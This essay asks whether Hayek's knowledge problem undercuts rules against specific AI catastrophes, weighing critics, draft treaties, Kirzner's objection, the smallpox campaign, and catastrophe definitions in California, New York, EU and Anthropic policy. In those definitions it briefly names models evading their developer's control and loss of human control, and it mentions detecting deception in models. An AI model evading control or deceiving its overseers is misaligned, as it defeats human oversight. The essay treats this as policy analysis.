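# Does Hayek's Knowledge Problem Apply to Preventing Specific AI Catastrophes?

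## Hayek's argument and its use against plans for AI

The knowledge problem is an argument about the limits of central direction. Its best-known version comes from a 1945 essay by Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992), an Austrian-born economist who won a Nobel Prize in 1974. Hayek argued that the knowledge needed for good economic decisions is scattered among many people who cannot pass all of it to a central authority, so a centrally directed economy will waste knowledge its members have. He made this argument in a dispute about socialism, and later writers turned it into a standard objection to many kinds of regulation. In 2026, critics are using it against proposals to control the development of advanced artificial intelligence.

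Defenders of such proposals reply that preventing a few defined disasters takes far less knowledge than running an economy. They also argue that a few companies hold the knowledge relevant to AI risk, whereas economic knowledge is spread among millions of people. How good these replies are depends on what Hayek claimed in his 1945 essay, which is more careful than the slogan people have made of it.

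### The 1945 essay

The dispute began in 1920, when the economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a society without private ownership of factories and machines could not have real market prices for them, and so could not allocate them efficiently. According to *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025), Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner answered in the 1930s that a planning board with enough information could set prices and production targets itself, and Hayek wrote mainly in response to them.

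Hayek's response, *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), begins by conceding that only a problem of logic would remain if one mind had all the relevant information, a settled ranking of what people want and a full list of the available means. Economists had already worked out that, in the solution, the rate at which one resource can replace another at the margin must be the same in every use. Suppose a tonne of steel does the work of two tonnes of timber in bridges and of three in ships. Moving a tonne of steel from bridges to ships, and two tonnes of timber the other way, leaves output unchanged and frees a tonne of timber. A planner with complete data would keep making such swaps until none remained.

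Hayek objected that nobody is ever in that position. The facts needed for the calculation exist only as incomplete and often contradictory fragments, each known to different people. He argued that a society's economic problem is how to use knowledge "not given to anyone in its totality", for purposes whose relative importance only those people know.

Hayek counted any decision about how to use resources as planning, so he did not oppose planning as such. The dispute was over who should plan. He defined central planning as "direction of the whole economic system according to one unified plan" and competition as planning by many separate people. Delegating planning to organised industries, which amounts to monopoly, falls somewhere between the two. He proposed comparing these arrangements by how fully they use existing knowledge. A market can do best on this test without being perfect, and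 Hayek doubted that any market is perfect.

The outcome of the test depends on the kind of knowledge at stake. Hayek admitted that a body of well-chosen experts may be best placed to command scientific knowledge, meaning knowledge of general rules, though he added that this only shifts the difficulty to choosing the experts. But people also have local knowledge, meaning knowledge of the particular circumstances of their own time and place. Someone knows that a machine stands idle half the week, or that a warehouse holds surplus stock which could cover an interruption in supply. A shipper earns a living by filling the empty holds of tramp steamers, and an estate agent's knowledge is almost all about which opportunities are open this month. Hayek thought local knowledge was just as useful to society as knowledge of a better technique, and complained that economists looked down on it.

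Local knowledge is hard to collect because it goes out of date. Economic problems arise only when something changes, as when a supplier fails to deliver and another has to step in at once. Statistics also leave much of this knowledge out. To report figures to a central office, someone has to combine items that differ in location, quality and other particulars, and a given decision may depend on exactly those differences. Hayek concluded that a planner would have to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

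That person, however, knows only the immediate surroundings and has to fit each decision into a much larger pattern. Hayek uses tin to show how this happens. Suppose that somewhere in the world a new use for tin appears, or a source of tin fails. The price rises. People who use tin need to know only that it has become more expensive, not what happened or where, and they use less of it. Some switch to substitutes, which raises the price of the substitutes, and then of the substitutes for those. Eventually tens of thousands of people have adjusted, without anyone ordering them to, to an event that perhaps a handful of them heard about. Hayek saw the price as a means of communication whose great merit is how little each participant has to know.

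Near the end of "The Use of Knowledge in Society", Hayek wrote that the difficulty arises with nearly all truly social phenomena, including language, and not only in economics. Critics of AI regulation can cite that sentence. Their opponents can reply that his definition of planning concerns whole economic systems, and that he accepted some prohibitions in other writings.

The word "tacit" now appears in almost every account of the knowledge problem, but it does not appear in Hayek's essay. It comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who observed that people know more than they can tell. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that someone shows in skilled action or judgement but cannot fully put into words. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* gives the example of a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a local business owner asks for more time to repay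 a loan. She is responding to his posture, the rhythm of his speech and small differences from earlier meetings, but could not list these cues if asked.

Machines can still acquire some tacit skills. Polanyi thought that no schooling in theory could replace a driver's skill, and self-driving cars are now highly capable. The Cosmos Institute concedes this in an essay, but answers that driving is a narrow physical task, whereas judging a borrower means interpreting intentions and social meanings. The essay also gives a harder case, knowledge that nobody has yet. Sony's surveys before 1979 found no demand for a tape player that could not record. Akio Morita, the company's co-founder, launched the Walkman anyway, and people discovered that they wanted one. A planner could not have learned this from anyone beforehand.

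### Computing power and bad motives

Two related objections to central control are often attributed to Hayek. The first is that planners lack computing power. In the 1960s Lange thought electronic computers had answered this objection, because they could solve the equations in less than a second. The second is Hayek's question of where planners would get the numbers that the equations need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek* goes further and suggests, as the most charitable reading, that there is no fact about what prices should be until people actually buy and sell.

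The other complaint is about planners' motives rather than their knowledge. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) notes that in the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s, Stalin had sufficient information and used it to extract as much grain as possible. Hayek's argument is supposed to hold even for planners who mean well, so we can't answer it by showing that a regulator is honest or support it by showing that a tyrant is dangerous.

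### What a plan for AI looks like

An AI plan is a deliberate scheme for getting the world safely through the arrival of advanced AI. Some plans would stop or slow the technology. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, contains a draft treaty to do this. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training any AI model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. Training that used between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need its approval and be monitored. Any cluster of AI chips with more computing power than sixteen Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be kept in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence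 (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) or that would make violations harder to detect.

Other plans would put development of the technology under joint control. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively recommends a single international project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined there as AI able to do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that governments set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, major decisions would need a two-thirds majority, and members would ban frontier training runs outside the project. The monopoly is meant to let the project slow down when something looks dangerous, without a close rival overtaking it.

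### Thierer and Dickinson

The use of Hayek's argument against plans for AI is new, but people have long extended the argument from central planning to regulation in general. Acemoglu observes that for decades they have invoked Hayek against price caps and rules on the release of new products, on the ground that any interference with prices hampers adaptation to change.

Adam Thierer, a long-standing critic of precautionary technology policy, criticised plans for AI in *What Hayek Can Teach Us About AI Safety*, published in City Journal on September 29, 2026. That month, staff had resigned from AI companies with public warnings, more than 1,300 AI company employees had signed a letter calling for "pacing the frontier", and the heads of several companies had asked for government help in slowing down. Thierer lists the proposals then in circulation: moratoria backed by global treaties, mandatory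 kill switches, nationalisation of leading laboratories, government shareholdings, licensing on the model of drug approval, and more than 1,800 bills in the American states.

Thierer traces all of them to worries about alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave in line with human goals and values. He argues that the alignment debate repeats the old calculation debate and the planner's mentality of treating society as a mathematical problem with a solution. He thinks Hayek would reply that alignment is "not a computable math equation", and that people who treat it as one will end up with authoritarian schemes. Thierer supports this with the warning against a "pretence of knowledge" in Hayek's Nobel lecture, then asks whose values an aligned system would follow and on whose authority.

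The question about values applies Hayek's 1945 essay faithfully. Hayek said that only individuals know the relative importance of their own ends, so an official who fixed one set of values for systems that more than a billion people use would be guessing at many people's ends. Thierer's separate worry about authoritarian control concerns how people use power, and it would remain even if the authorities knew everything. The article also groups its listed proposals together, although a body that licenses every AI product would need different knowledge from one that can switch off a particular system.

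Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, makes the fuller legal case in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). He argues that legislators cannot know enough to write good law for a specific new technology, and AI is his main example. To design a rule that maximises welfare, a legislature would need scientific information and also information about individual circumstances and preferences.

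To regulate self-driving cars, for example, lawmakers would need scientific knowledge of what cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) can and cannot do, and of how the decision-making software works. That is hard to learn, and learning it from the industry gives the industry a chance to shape the rules. Even if lawmakers did learn it, they would still need to know how people in different towns behave in traffic, how much risk each person will tolerate, how each would trade convenience against safety, and how local weather and road conditions might affect the cars.

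Dickinson thinks the real barrier is the knowledge on the second list. Much of it is tacit, and some does not exist until circumstances force a person to choose. Dickinson had recently bought a house and had to decide how much fire insurance to take out, given its construction, the local fire department's response times and a personal distaste for risk. Nobody, including Dickinson, knew the answer before that decision. In Dickinson's view, larger datasets and better AI do not change this, which creates a paradox in which officials can gather more information than ever and still lack what they need. Dickinson writes that their rules will misfire "not out of malice, but out of epistemic impossibility".

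Dickinson points out that after at least a century of interest in the question, researchers still disagree about whether moderate drinking is good or bad for health, and asks what hope there is of writing wise law about generative AI. The comparison is a fair argument for caution, but it fits Hayek's argument less well than some of the other evidence does. Shared ignorance and dispersed knowledge are both reasons for caution in making law, and Hayek wrote about dispersed knowledge. The answer about alcohol is not scattered among drinkers, because nobody has it. Leaving the choice to individuals lets them apply their own tastes and tolerance for risk, but it does not tell them what alcohol does to the heart.

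The question of what a rule suppresses is closer to Hayek's argument. A ban on deceptive political deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated recordings or images, might protect some voters. It might also make people too afraid of liability to release AI-made parody that would have persuaded others. Dickinson says that no one knows which effect is larger, but that legislators act as if someone does. A guess in a statute is also harder to correct than one in a business plan, because the law punishes people who depart from it and legislatures seldom repeal laws.

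Dickinson's alternative is the common law, the body of general rules on injury, contract and fraud that judges have built up case by case. Courts apply old principles to new facts one dispute at a time, so no legislature has to foresee the technology. For example, fraud law and general consumer-protection statutes already forbid deceiving customers by any method, including fake countdown timers on shopping sites. Dickinson accepts some new law, but wants it to be rare, modest and general.

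The state laws that the article criticizes deal with deepfakes, manipulative interfaces, discriminatory algorithms and data sharing. Most of these harms happen often and leave a victim who can sue, and judge-made law develops best under those conditions. Courts have much less experience to draw on when the first case is a catastrophe.

Acemoglu accepts Hayek's case for decentralisation, as Thierer and Dickinson do, but draws the opposite conclusion about regulation. A few very large companies lead the development of AI, and their business is to centralise information, so keeping knowledge and decisions dispersed may require rules that restrain those companies.

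### The objection in numbered form

With the rhetoric removed, the objection to AI plans comes to this:

1. Good decisions about the matter in hand need a certain body of knowledge.
2. That knowledge lies dispersed among many people, and part of it is tacit.
3. It cannot reach a central authority in usable form and in time.
4. So central direction will do worse than decentralised adjustment.

*The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) describes Hayek's argument as an epistemic diagnosis joined to an institutional claim. In the list, (2) and (3) are the diagnosis and (4) is the institutional claim. Premise (1) usually goes unstated, and for the running of an economy it hardly needs stating, since the decisions are about everything that everyone makes and wants. The conclusion, as in 1945, is a comparison with a decentralised alternative, which is the price system in Hayek's tin example and the courts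 in Dickinson's argument.

The scope reply is that (1) is false for narrow goals. On this view, Hayek's argument is about allocating resources among many ends, and preventing one defined harm is a different sort of task. The reply applies to a defined failure mode, which is a disaster that people can describe in advance precisely enough to write a rule against it. For instance, an authority whose only job is to stop an engineered pandemic doesn't need to know how much each person values convenience over safety in a car.

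According to the concentration reply, (2) is false. On this view, some plans do need a good deal of knowledge, but the relevant part is held by a few frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Planners would then only need to question those firms, rather than gather local knowledge scattered among many people.

Either reply, if correct, would block the objection, because the argument depends on all its premises. But that would not show that a given plan is good, since the plan could still fail through abuse of power or because no one, including the authority, understands the danger.

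Premise (3) needs to be tested separately, because knowledge concentrated in one firm may still not reach regulators. According to Dickinson, regulators struggle to hire people with current expertise in machine learning, and even expert staff lack a sense of how companies use the technology in practice. Dickinson considers knowledge of how users behave, how engineers adjust a system after release and how a firm weighs one goal against another to be local, tacit and hard to transfer from firm to state. If that is right, regulators could lack this knowledge even if the concentration reply is correct about who holds it.

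Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's formal model, which restates Hayek, shows how much depends on whether knowledge can be transferred. It has a headquarters and two local managers, such as those of a café chain. Each manager has local knowledge, such as the tastes of the neighbourhood, and each café's physical assets are worthless without that knowledge. The parties choose who will own the assets, then decide how much effort to invest, and finally divide the proceeds according to what each would add to every group that could form.

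Suppose first that managers cannot hand over what they know. Headquarters' incentive to invest then does not depend on who owns the cafés, because a café earns nothing without its manager's knowledge. A manager who owns the café has a stronger incentive to put in effort than one who does not, because that effort also raises what the manager could earn alone if talks with headquarters broke down. Total surplus is therefore higher when the manager owns the café, which is Hayek's conclusion.

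Now suppose that the knowledge can move. Let λ be the factor by which a manager's effort yields more when headquarters directs both cafés together. Let α be the share of the value of a manager's effort, when working with headquarters on one café, that the manager could realise alone. Central ownership is then certain to do better whenever λ > 1 + 3α. If managers can realise a fifth of the value alone, a coordination gain of more than 60% is enough. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think that AI is making knowledge easier to move, because it turns tacit skill into data that a company can copy and send. Their model covers the surplus of a business and includes no catastrophes, so the inequality does not apply to AI plans. But the model's two cases show that the result can reverse when the only change is that the knowledge can move.

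## Whether the argument reaches rules against a single harm

The scope reply starts from the claim that preventing a catastrophe involves a single end that nearly everyone shares. An economy, by contrast, serves countless ends, and only individuals know how much each one matters to them. Steel used in a hospital cannot also go into a bridge, and no official can look up what the patients and the travellers would give for it.

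### Versions of the reply

No defender of an AI plan appears to have set out the reply in full, though parts of it can be found in work written for other purposes. The work closest to Hayek is *The Knowledge Problem and AI Governance* (2026), about a dispute in which Pentagon officials pressed the AI company Anthropic to set aside some of its own safety judgements. It interprets Hayek as objecting to officials who make particular technical decisions without the local knowledge those decisions need. On this interpretation, the state may still set general goals, pass laws and prohibit especially dangerous uses.

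Dean Ball, a policy writer and self-described classical liberal, opposes almost all AI regulation, including pauses and bans, but supports state action against catastrophic misuse of AI. One reason he gives in Hyperdimensional's *Before Leviathan Wakes* is that a company has little incentive to spend money now on preventing damage far greater than the company is worth. If someone used an $800 billion company's model for a cyberattack that did $5 trillion of damage, the company would go bankrupt long before it had paid. *apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on ai* goes further and argues that even a libertarian can favour shutting AI development down, just as a libertarian can object to being punched. Its preferred policy is to make AI companies buy insurance against an apocalypse, at premiums that reckless companies could not afford.

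These two arguments are about incentives and harm to others. Someone could accept both and still think the state knows too little to act well. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance* takes roughly this position, arguing that government cannot regulate AI effectively at all.

To meet that answer, a defender of the scope reply has to explain why a prohibition takes less knowledge than a plan. Part of the explanation is that a planner who moves steel from hospitals to bridges ranks some people's purposes above others', and needs to know what those purposes are worth to them. But almost every purpose depends on survival, so an authority can take survival as given without asking anyone to rank it. The shipper and the estate agent in Hayek's 1945 essay, for example, want different things, but neither can get them after an engineered pandemic has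 killed most of their customers.

A prohibition also requires an authority to decide less than a plan does. A planning board must tell each factory what to make, in what amount and from which materials, and must revise its orders whenever conditions change. A prohibition removes a few options and leaves the choice among the rest to people with local knowledge. The authority does not have to find an optimum, unlike a planner allocating steel and timber. A fence set well back from a cliff keeps people from falling even if nobody has measured exactly where the edge is, although they lose the use of some safe ground.

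The weak step in the reply is assuming that people who share an end also agree on what to give up for it. Almost everyone wants to avoid a catastrophe, but a patient with a fatal disease who hopes that AI will find a cure may accept a risk that a healthy parent of small children would refuse. People's private rankings matter again once prevention requires serious sacrifice. The reply therefore works best for rules that require little sacrifice compared with the harm, or for harms so bad that ordinary differences in people's appetite for risk would not change the conclusion.

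### What Hayek accepted in 1944

Hayek's writing supports much of this. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he again criticized central planning, but he warned readers not to confuse opposition to it with dogmatic laissez-faire. He rejected attempts to control the prices or quantities of particular goods, because prices then stop reflecting changes in circumstances and mislead everyone who relies on them. But he thought limits on methods of production "may be well worth while", even though they raise costs. His examples were bans on certain poisonous substances, compulsory precautions in using them, limits on working hours and sanitary rules.

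Hayek attached three conditions. The restriction must affect all potential producers equally, it must not be an indirect way of controlling prices and quantities, and its advantages must exceed its social costs.

The same chapter discusses harms that prices don't reflect. Competition works only if owners suffer for the damage their property does to others, and Hayek listed cases where no legal arrangement can ensure that they do, including deforestation, some methods of farming, and factory smoke and noise. In these cases he accepted direct regulation by authority as a substitute for prices, but insisted that this did not justify suppressing competition where it can work. Ball's cyberattack is an extreme case of the same failure, because the victims would bear 84% of the damage even if the courts took everything the company had.

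So Hayek had no general objection to rules against specific dangers. Whether he could have accepted a cap on AI training depends on whether the cap meets his conditions, and some existing plans meet them better than others.

The upper limit in the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would meet the condition of equal treatment, because it would apply to every training run. Like a ban on a poison, it names no company and binds future entrants as well as present ones. But for the smaller runs that need approval, equal treatment would depend on how officials used their discretion. Forethought's international project would fail the condition outright, since members would ban frontier training by anyone else. Elsewhere in the book, Hayek called it privilege when an authority allows only particular people to produce something.

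Hayek wanted lawmakers to write general rules without knowing whom the rules would help or hurt, but a lawmaker who imposes even a uniform cap on AI training can name the few companies it will affect. He allowed that building regulations and factory laws also have short-run effects on known people, and asked only that these effects not guide the law. He admitted that as such effects grow, it becomes harder to tell general rules from rules meant to help or hurt particular people. A cap set just above the largest model that an established company had already trained would protect that company, even though the cap applied equally to everyone.

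Whether a cap controls quantities depends on what counts as the product. A limit on the computing power in one training run resembles a limit on the pressure in a boiler. Developers could still train any number of smaller models and sell any amount of the resulting service at any price. If a more capable model counts as a different product, the cap cuts its quantity to zero, but so does a ban on a poison, which Hayek accepted. He worried that controls stop prices from carrying information, and a flat prohibition leaves the prices of everything still permitted free to move.

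Other proposals come closer to the central planning Hayek criticised. Under Plan A, a 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China would track all advanced AI chips and hold developers to a common ceiling that rises over time. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends the plan and compares its rules with those for medicines such as Xanax, whose makers and sellers must register and submit to inspection. Registered factories and secure data centres are precautions of the kind Hayek had in mind.

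Plan A also contains controls on quantity. Middle powers would receive a share of computing power in return for joining. And because 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, linked together, could train a frontier model, governments might have to act if production of consumer hardware were on course to double. One option is to limit total output with tradable permits, which would also control quantity. The other is to redesign consumer chips so that they cannot train AI. Astral Codex Ten expects the redesign, which would be a rule about methods of production.

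Comparing a rule's advantages with its social costs is harder, because the knowledge problem applies again. Hayek called this comparison the only question in such cases but did not explain how a government would make it. The social costs of a cap include the loss of every use of a more capable model that somebody would have valued, and knowledge of those uses is dispersed in just the way he described. The economics blog Knowledge Problem reports the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's pragmatic answer that regulators do have substantial amounts of information. That may be enough for pollutants or car safety, but it is less reassuring for a product that does not exist yet.

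Astral Codex Ten estimates that Plan A's chip rules might raise the price of AI chips by a few percent, while the price of a given amount of computing power falls by about 30% a year. It also estimates that the rules might move the chip industry from around the 50th percentile of American industries to the 95th for regulatory burden. These estimates cover the burden of registration and inspection, though. The main loss from a ceiling is the value of the models that nobody may train, which chip prices do not measure.

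Some arithmetic shows how much precision the test demands. Let L be the loss from a catastrophe, Δp the amount by which a rule lowers its probability, and C everything the rule costs. The rule is worth having if

Δp × L > C.

With Ball's figure of $5 trillion for L, cutting the probability by one percentage point is worth $50 billion. A long-lasting cap on the most capable models could easily cost more than that, so a regulator would need to know C fairly well. If the catastrophe would instead kill all eight billion people, and each life is counted at only $1 million, L becomes $8,000 trillion. The same cut is then worth $80 trillion, or about two-thirds of a year's world output, and the regulator's estimate of C could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing whether the cap is worthwhile. For the worst cases, the scope reply is right that a regulator does not need detailed knowledge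 of what people would have done with the forbidden models.

The difficulty is then estimating Δp, the amount by which a given cap would lower the probability of human extinction. Nobody has a good estimate, and if the true figure is close to zero, or negative because the cap drives development into secret, a large L does not help the case for the cap. This is a serious gap, but a market would not fill it either, because nobody has the missing knowledge, as with the effects of moderate drinking.

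### General rules and particular orders

Hayek's preference for prohibitions comes from the knowledge problem. In his chapter on planning and the rule of law, he compared the Highway Code, which tells drivers how to behave in certain types of situation, with an official telling each driver where to go. He thought the state should keep to rules like the Highway Code and leave whatever depends on local knowledge to individuals. A planner cannot keep to such rules, because no general principle settles how many pigs farmers should raise, how many buses should run or which coal mines should stay open. Officials have to decide these things case by case and weigh one group's interests against another's.

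A ban on training above a published limit is a general rule, like those in the Highway Code. Managing an international AI project would be closer to Hayek's examples of a government deciding how many pigs to raise or buses to run, since the project's directors would have to decide what to train, when, and for whose benefit.

Hayek took a stricter position in later work, where he held that legitimate laws are general, apply equally to everyone and consist mostly of prohibitions. Makovi (2016) collects the passages in *The Freedom of the Prices* and concludes that they rule out most modern regulation, because it orders particular actions to achieve particular results. He also answers an early version of the scope reply, made in 1945 by the British economist E. F. M. Durbin, who complained that Hayek had attacked only comprehensive planning, which hardly anyone in Britain wanted. Makovi replies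 that any intervention, however small, replaces a private decision with a political one.

That reply is about liberty, and it would hold even if officials knew everything. It also conflicts with Hayek's statement in 1944 that a government may ban a poison, because it implies, as Makovi puts it, that no legitimate law may single out a specific activity. The later passages are more useful as a guide to writing rules. In them, Hayek objected to subjecting private conduct to special commands or permissions from administrative agencies. That objection applies to the treaty's approval procedure and to Plan A's requirement that owners of AI chips get permission before reselling them, but not to a flat cap.

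Karl Popper, a philosopher of science and a friend of Hayek's, offers a case from outside economics for narrow prevention. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) he contrasted the utopian reformer, who designs a good society and rebuilds everything to fit, with the piecemeal engineer, who fights the greatest and most urgent evils. Popper thought people could agree about suffering in front of them much more easily than about an ideal. He also thought a reformer who changes one institution at a time can see what went wrong and correct it, while one who changes everything at once cannot tell which change did the damage. He shared Hayek's view of knowledge, and wrote in *The Poverty of Historicism* that it is easy to centralise power but not the knowledge needed to use it wisely, which is spread over many minds. He saw no conflict between that view and public action against definite evils.

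AI catastrophe fits Popper's model only in part. The evils he had in mind, such as poverty, unemployment and disease, already existed, so people could see whether a measure reduced them. No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so people cannot observe whether a measure makes one less likely. Popper also wanted reforms small enough that mistakes would do little harm, and a worldwide cap on training is one very large experiment with nothing to compare it against. However, governments can lift a cap that turns out to be a mistake, but they cannot undo the disaster it was meant to prevent.

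### Kirzner's objection

The best argument against the scope reply is that a narrow rule can have wide effects that nobody can see. Israel Kirzner, an economist at New York University, made this argument in his essay "The Perils of Regulation" (1979), and more briefly in *Competition, Regulation, and the Market Process* (1982).

Kirzner starts from how markets correct mistakes. If a seller accepts less for an item than buyers elsewhere would pay, anyone who notices can profit by buying at the low price and selling at the high one, which removes the error. Inventors have the same incentive. Someone who sees a new use for cheap materials can profit from it, and everyone then learns that the use exists. Profit draws people towards errors that no one had identified, and regulators have no such incentive. Kirzner worried more that controls may block activities which nobody has yet envisaged. Unlike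 the shortage of flats that a rent freeze causes, an invention that never happens is invisible, so it cannot appear in the comparison of advantages and costs that Hayek asked for.

For AI, the blocked activities might have led to discoveries about safety. Researchers might find a reliable way to detect deception in a model only by working with models above the cap. Nobody can say which discoveries would be blocked. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argued similarly against early proposals for regulating frontier models, claiming that people will not truly understand the impacts of advanced AI until they create it. According to Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with Ball, regulation also creates path dependency, in which early choices constrain later ones, so premature rules could cause the outcomes they were meant to prevent.

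A policy can face this objection even if it has a single target. *The Perils of Regulating COVID–19* applies Kirzner's analysis to American pandemic policy, whose aim was about as widely shared as any policy's. According to the paper, stay-at-home orders and the closure of "non-essential" businesses stifled discovery by entrepreneurs, and stimulus programmes redirected effort.

Kirzner called discoveries of that sort superfluous, because only the regulation makes them worth looking for. After Berlin froze many rents in 2020, for example, a start-up called mbly soon began buying landlords' furniture and leasing it to their tenants at a price the freeze did not cover. A cap on training compute would similarly reward anyone who could get the same capability from less computing power. This may be the most damaging form of the objection, since the cap encourages the discovery that defeats it.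 Legislators can then extend the rule to research on efficiency, as the draft treaty does, but each extension makes the rule a little less specific to a single harm.

Kirzner's own premises nevertheless limit his argument. He judged regulation by consumers' preferences, and the process he admired depends on people seeing their mistakes as losses and then trying something else. That process can't correct a mistake that kills the people who would have learned from it. In smaller catastrophes, a company that would go bankrupt after $800 billion of damage earns nothing extra by preventing the next $4 trillion, so profit gives it no reason to look for ways to do so. Market discovery is therefore weakest for the harms to which the scope reply would apply a rule.

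The argument from unlisted discoveries can also support either side. A cap may block a safety technique that nobody can describe, but a race between companies may also block one by leaving researchers no time to find it before the next model arrives. Neither possible loss outweighs the other unless there is a reason to think it is larger. Kirzner's reason was that free entry and profit produce more discoveries overall, which is persuasive for consumer goods but much less so for safety techniques whose benefits go mostly to strangers.

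Another question is whether regulators can improve rules as they learn. Kirzner thought that regulators have no process for finding out what they do not know. Hurwitz and Manne (2023) propose treating regulation as a discovery process that adapts to the information it produces, but observe that legislatures usually ask agencies to reduce uncertainty instead. *The Perils of Regulating COVID–19* recommends several overlapping decision-makers who try different policies and copy what works. This is good advice for lockdowns, where one state's failure stays largely inside that state. It is riskier for a harm that spreads everywhere, because a state that tries having no rule exposes all the others. But regulators could set the same goal for everyone and let people experiment with how to reach it.

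### One end, changing means

The eradication of smallpox worked this way. The World Health Assembly adopted the goal in 1959, and the World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified campaign in 1967. The disease was still endemic in 31 countries that year, and WHO later estimated that it had infected 10 to 15 million people and killed about two million. The goal, zero cases, was simple and could be set without consulting consumers.

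At first, the campaign relied mainly on mass vaccination, aiming to reach at least 80% of the population in each affected country, although its plan also called for finding and reporting cases. Mass vaccination suits a central office because it requires a population figure, a target percentage and a supply of vaccine, but little knowledge of any particular village.

William Foege, an American doctor working in eastern Nigeria, developed the alternative in December 1966 because he had too little vaccine to protect everyone during a smallpox outbreak. He asked missionaries by radio where the cases were, and they sent runners to the villages around them to find out. His team vaccinated people in the affected villages, then in places where local markets and family ties suggested the disease would spread next. By the summer of 1967 smallpox seemed to have disappeared from the region, although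 vaccinators had reached fewer than half of its people.

Health workers in other countries took up this method, which became known as surveillance and containment. It mattered most in densely populated India, where the disease kept spreading despite years of mass vaccination. From the autumn of 1973, large teams of Indian health workers went from house to house with a picture of a child with smallpox, asking whether anyone had seen such a rash. They also asked schoolchildren and people in markets, and later offered rewards for reports of new cases. India's last case was in May 1975. The last person anywhere to catch smallpox naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, in October 1977. The World Health Assembly declared the disease eradicated in May 1980.

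The smallpox campaign could not have run on official statistics. Governments reported about 131,000 cases to WHO for 1967, roughly 1% of the real total. Villagers and schoolteachers knew about the rest, and their knowledge was local in Hayek's sense and went out of date within weeks. Private firms also provided some of the means. The drug company Wyeth invented the forked needle that vaccinators used from about 1968, which made the vaccine go about four times as far.

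The scope reply conflates knowledge of people's ends with knowledge of means. Because the smallpox campaign had a single shared end, WHO did not have to know how millions of people ranked their purposes, but it still needed dispersed knowledge about means. The campaign succeeded after its organisers stopped treating a vaccination percentage as the main measure of success. This is a reason for an AI plan to fix the outcome to avoid without permanently fixing one method of avoiding it. A treaty whose text sets a specific number of operations has a problem here, because it fixes the method.

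One proposal for AI makes this division explicit. Governments would set safety goals in terms of outcomes, and licensed private bodies, called independent verification organisations, would check whether AI systems meet them. Ball supports similar private institutions between the state and the AI companies. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) grants that the idea goes beyond traditional regulation, because it shapes companies' incentives and draws on outside expertise without dictating how they design their systems, but is sceptical about how independent such bodies would be. Verification would also be harder than it was for the smallpox teams, who could check every week whether a village had new cases. A body that certifies an AI system against catastrophe has to judge whether the system meets the goal before any catastrophe could show that it doesn't.

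## Whether an AI catastrophe can be defined in advance

The smallpox teams carried a picture of the disease from door to door, and a villager who had never heard of the World Health Organization could say whether a child in the house matched it. Nobody writing rules for AI has an equivalent. The scope reply depends on rules aimed at a defined failure mode, so its defenders need a description of an AI catastrophe that works about as well as the picture did.

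A usable definition has four parts. It names an outcome, such as a case of smallpox. It gives a causal path to that outcome, which for smallpox was close contact with an infected person. It names a warning sign that people can measure before most of the damage happens, such as the first rash in a village. It also sets the point at which someone has to act, which late in the smallpox campaign was a single confirmed case. Without the last two parts, a definition may describe a disaster accurately, but nobody can tell from it when to act.

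### Definitions in law and company policy

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places safety duties on companies that develop the largest AI models. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The statute lists three ways this could happen. The model could give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It could, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it could evade the control of its developer or user.

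New York's RAISE Act has the same definition but does not take effect until January 1, 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that legislators amended the act to bring it closer to California's law. Illinois has since enacted a broadly similar law.

The European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, whose duties for such models began to apply the following month. Signatories must assess four "systemic risks": help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. The code sets no minimum number of deaths or level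 of financial loss, and it requires signatories to look for other risks as well.

Companies also write their own definitions. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has since revised, set one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use such a weapon. A higher threshold covered substantial help to the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. A model that reached either threshold needed stronger safeguards.

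| | Outcome | Causal path | Warning sign | Point at which to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Three listed paths | Each large developer chooses | Each large developer chooses |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, safety, rights or society, with no figure | Four listed risks, plus any the company finds | Each company sets measurable tiers | Each company chooses |
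| Anthropic's 2025 policy | No figure | Help to people with basic training, or to a state programme | Results of tests for that ability | When Anthropic can no longer rule out that a model has the ability |

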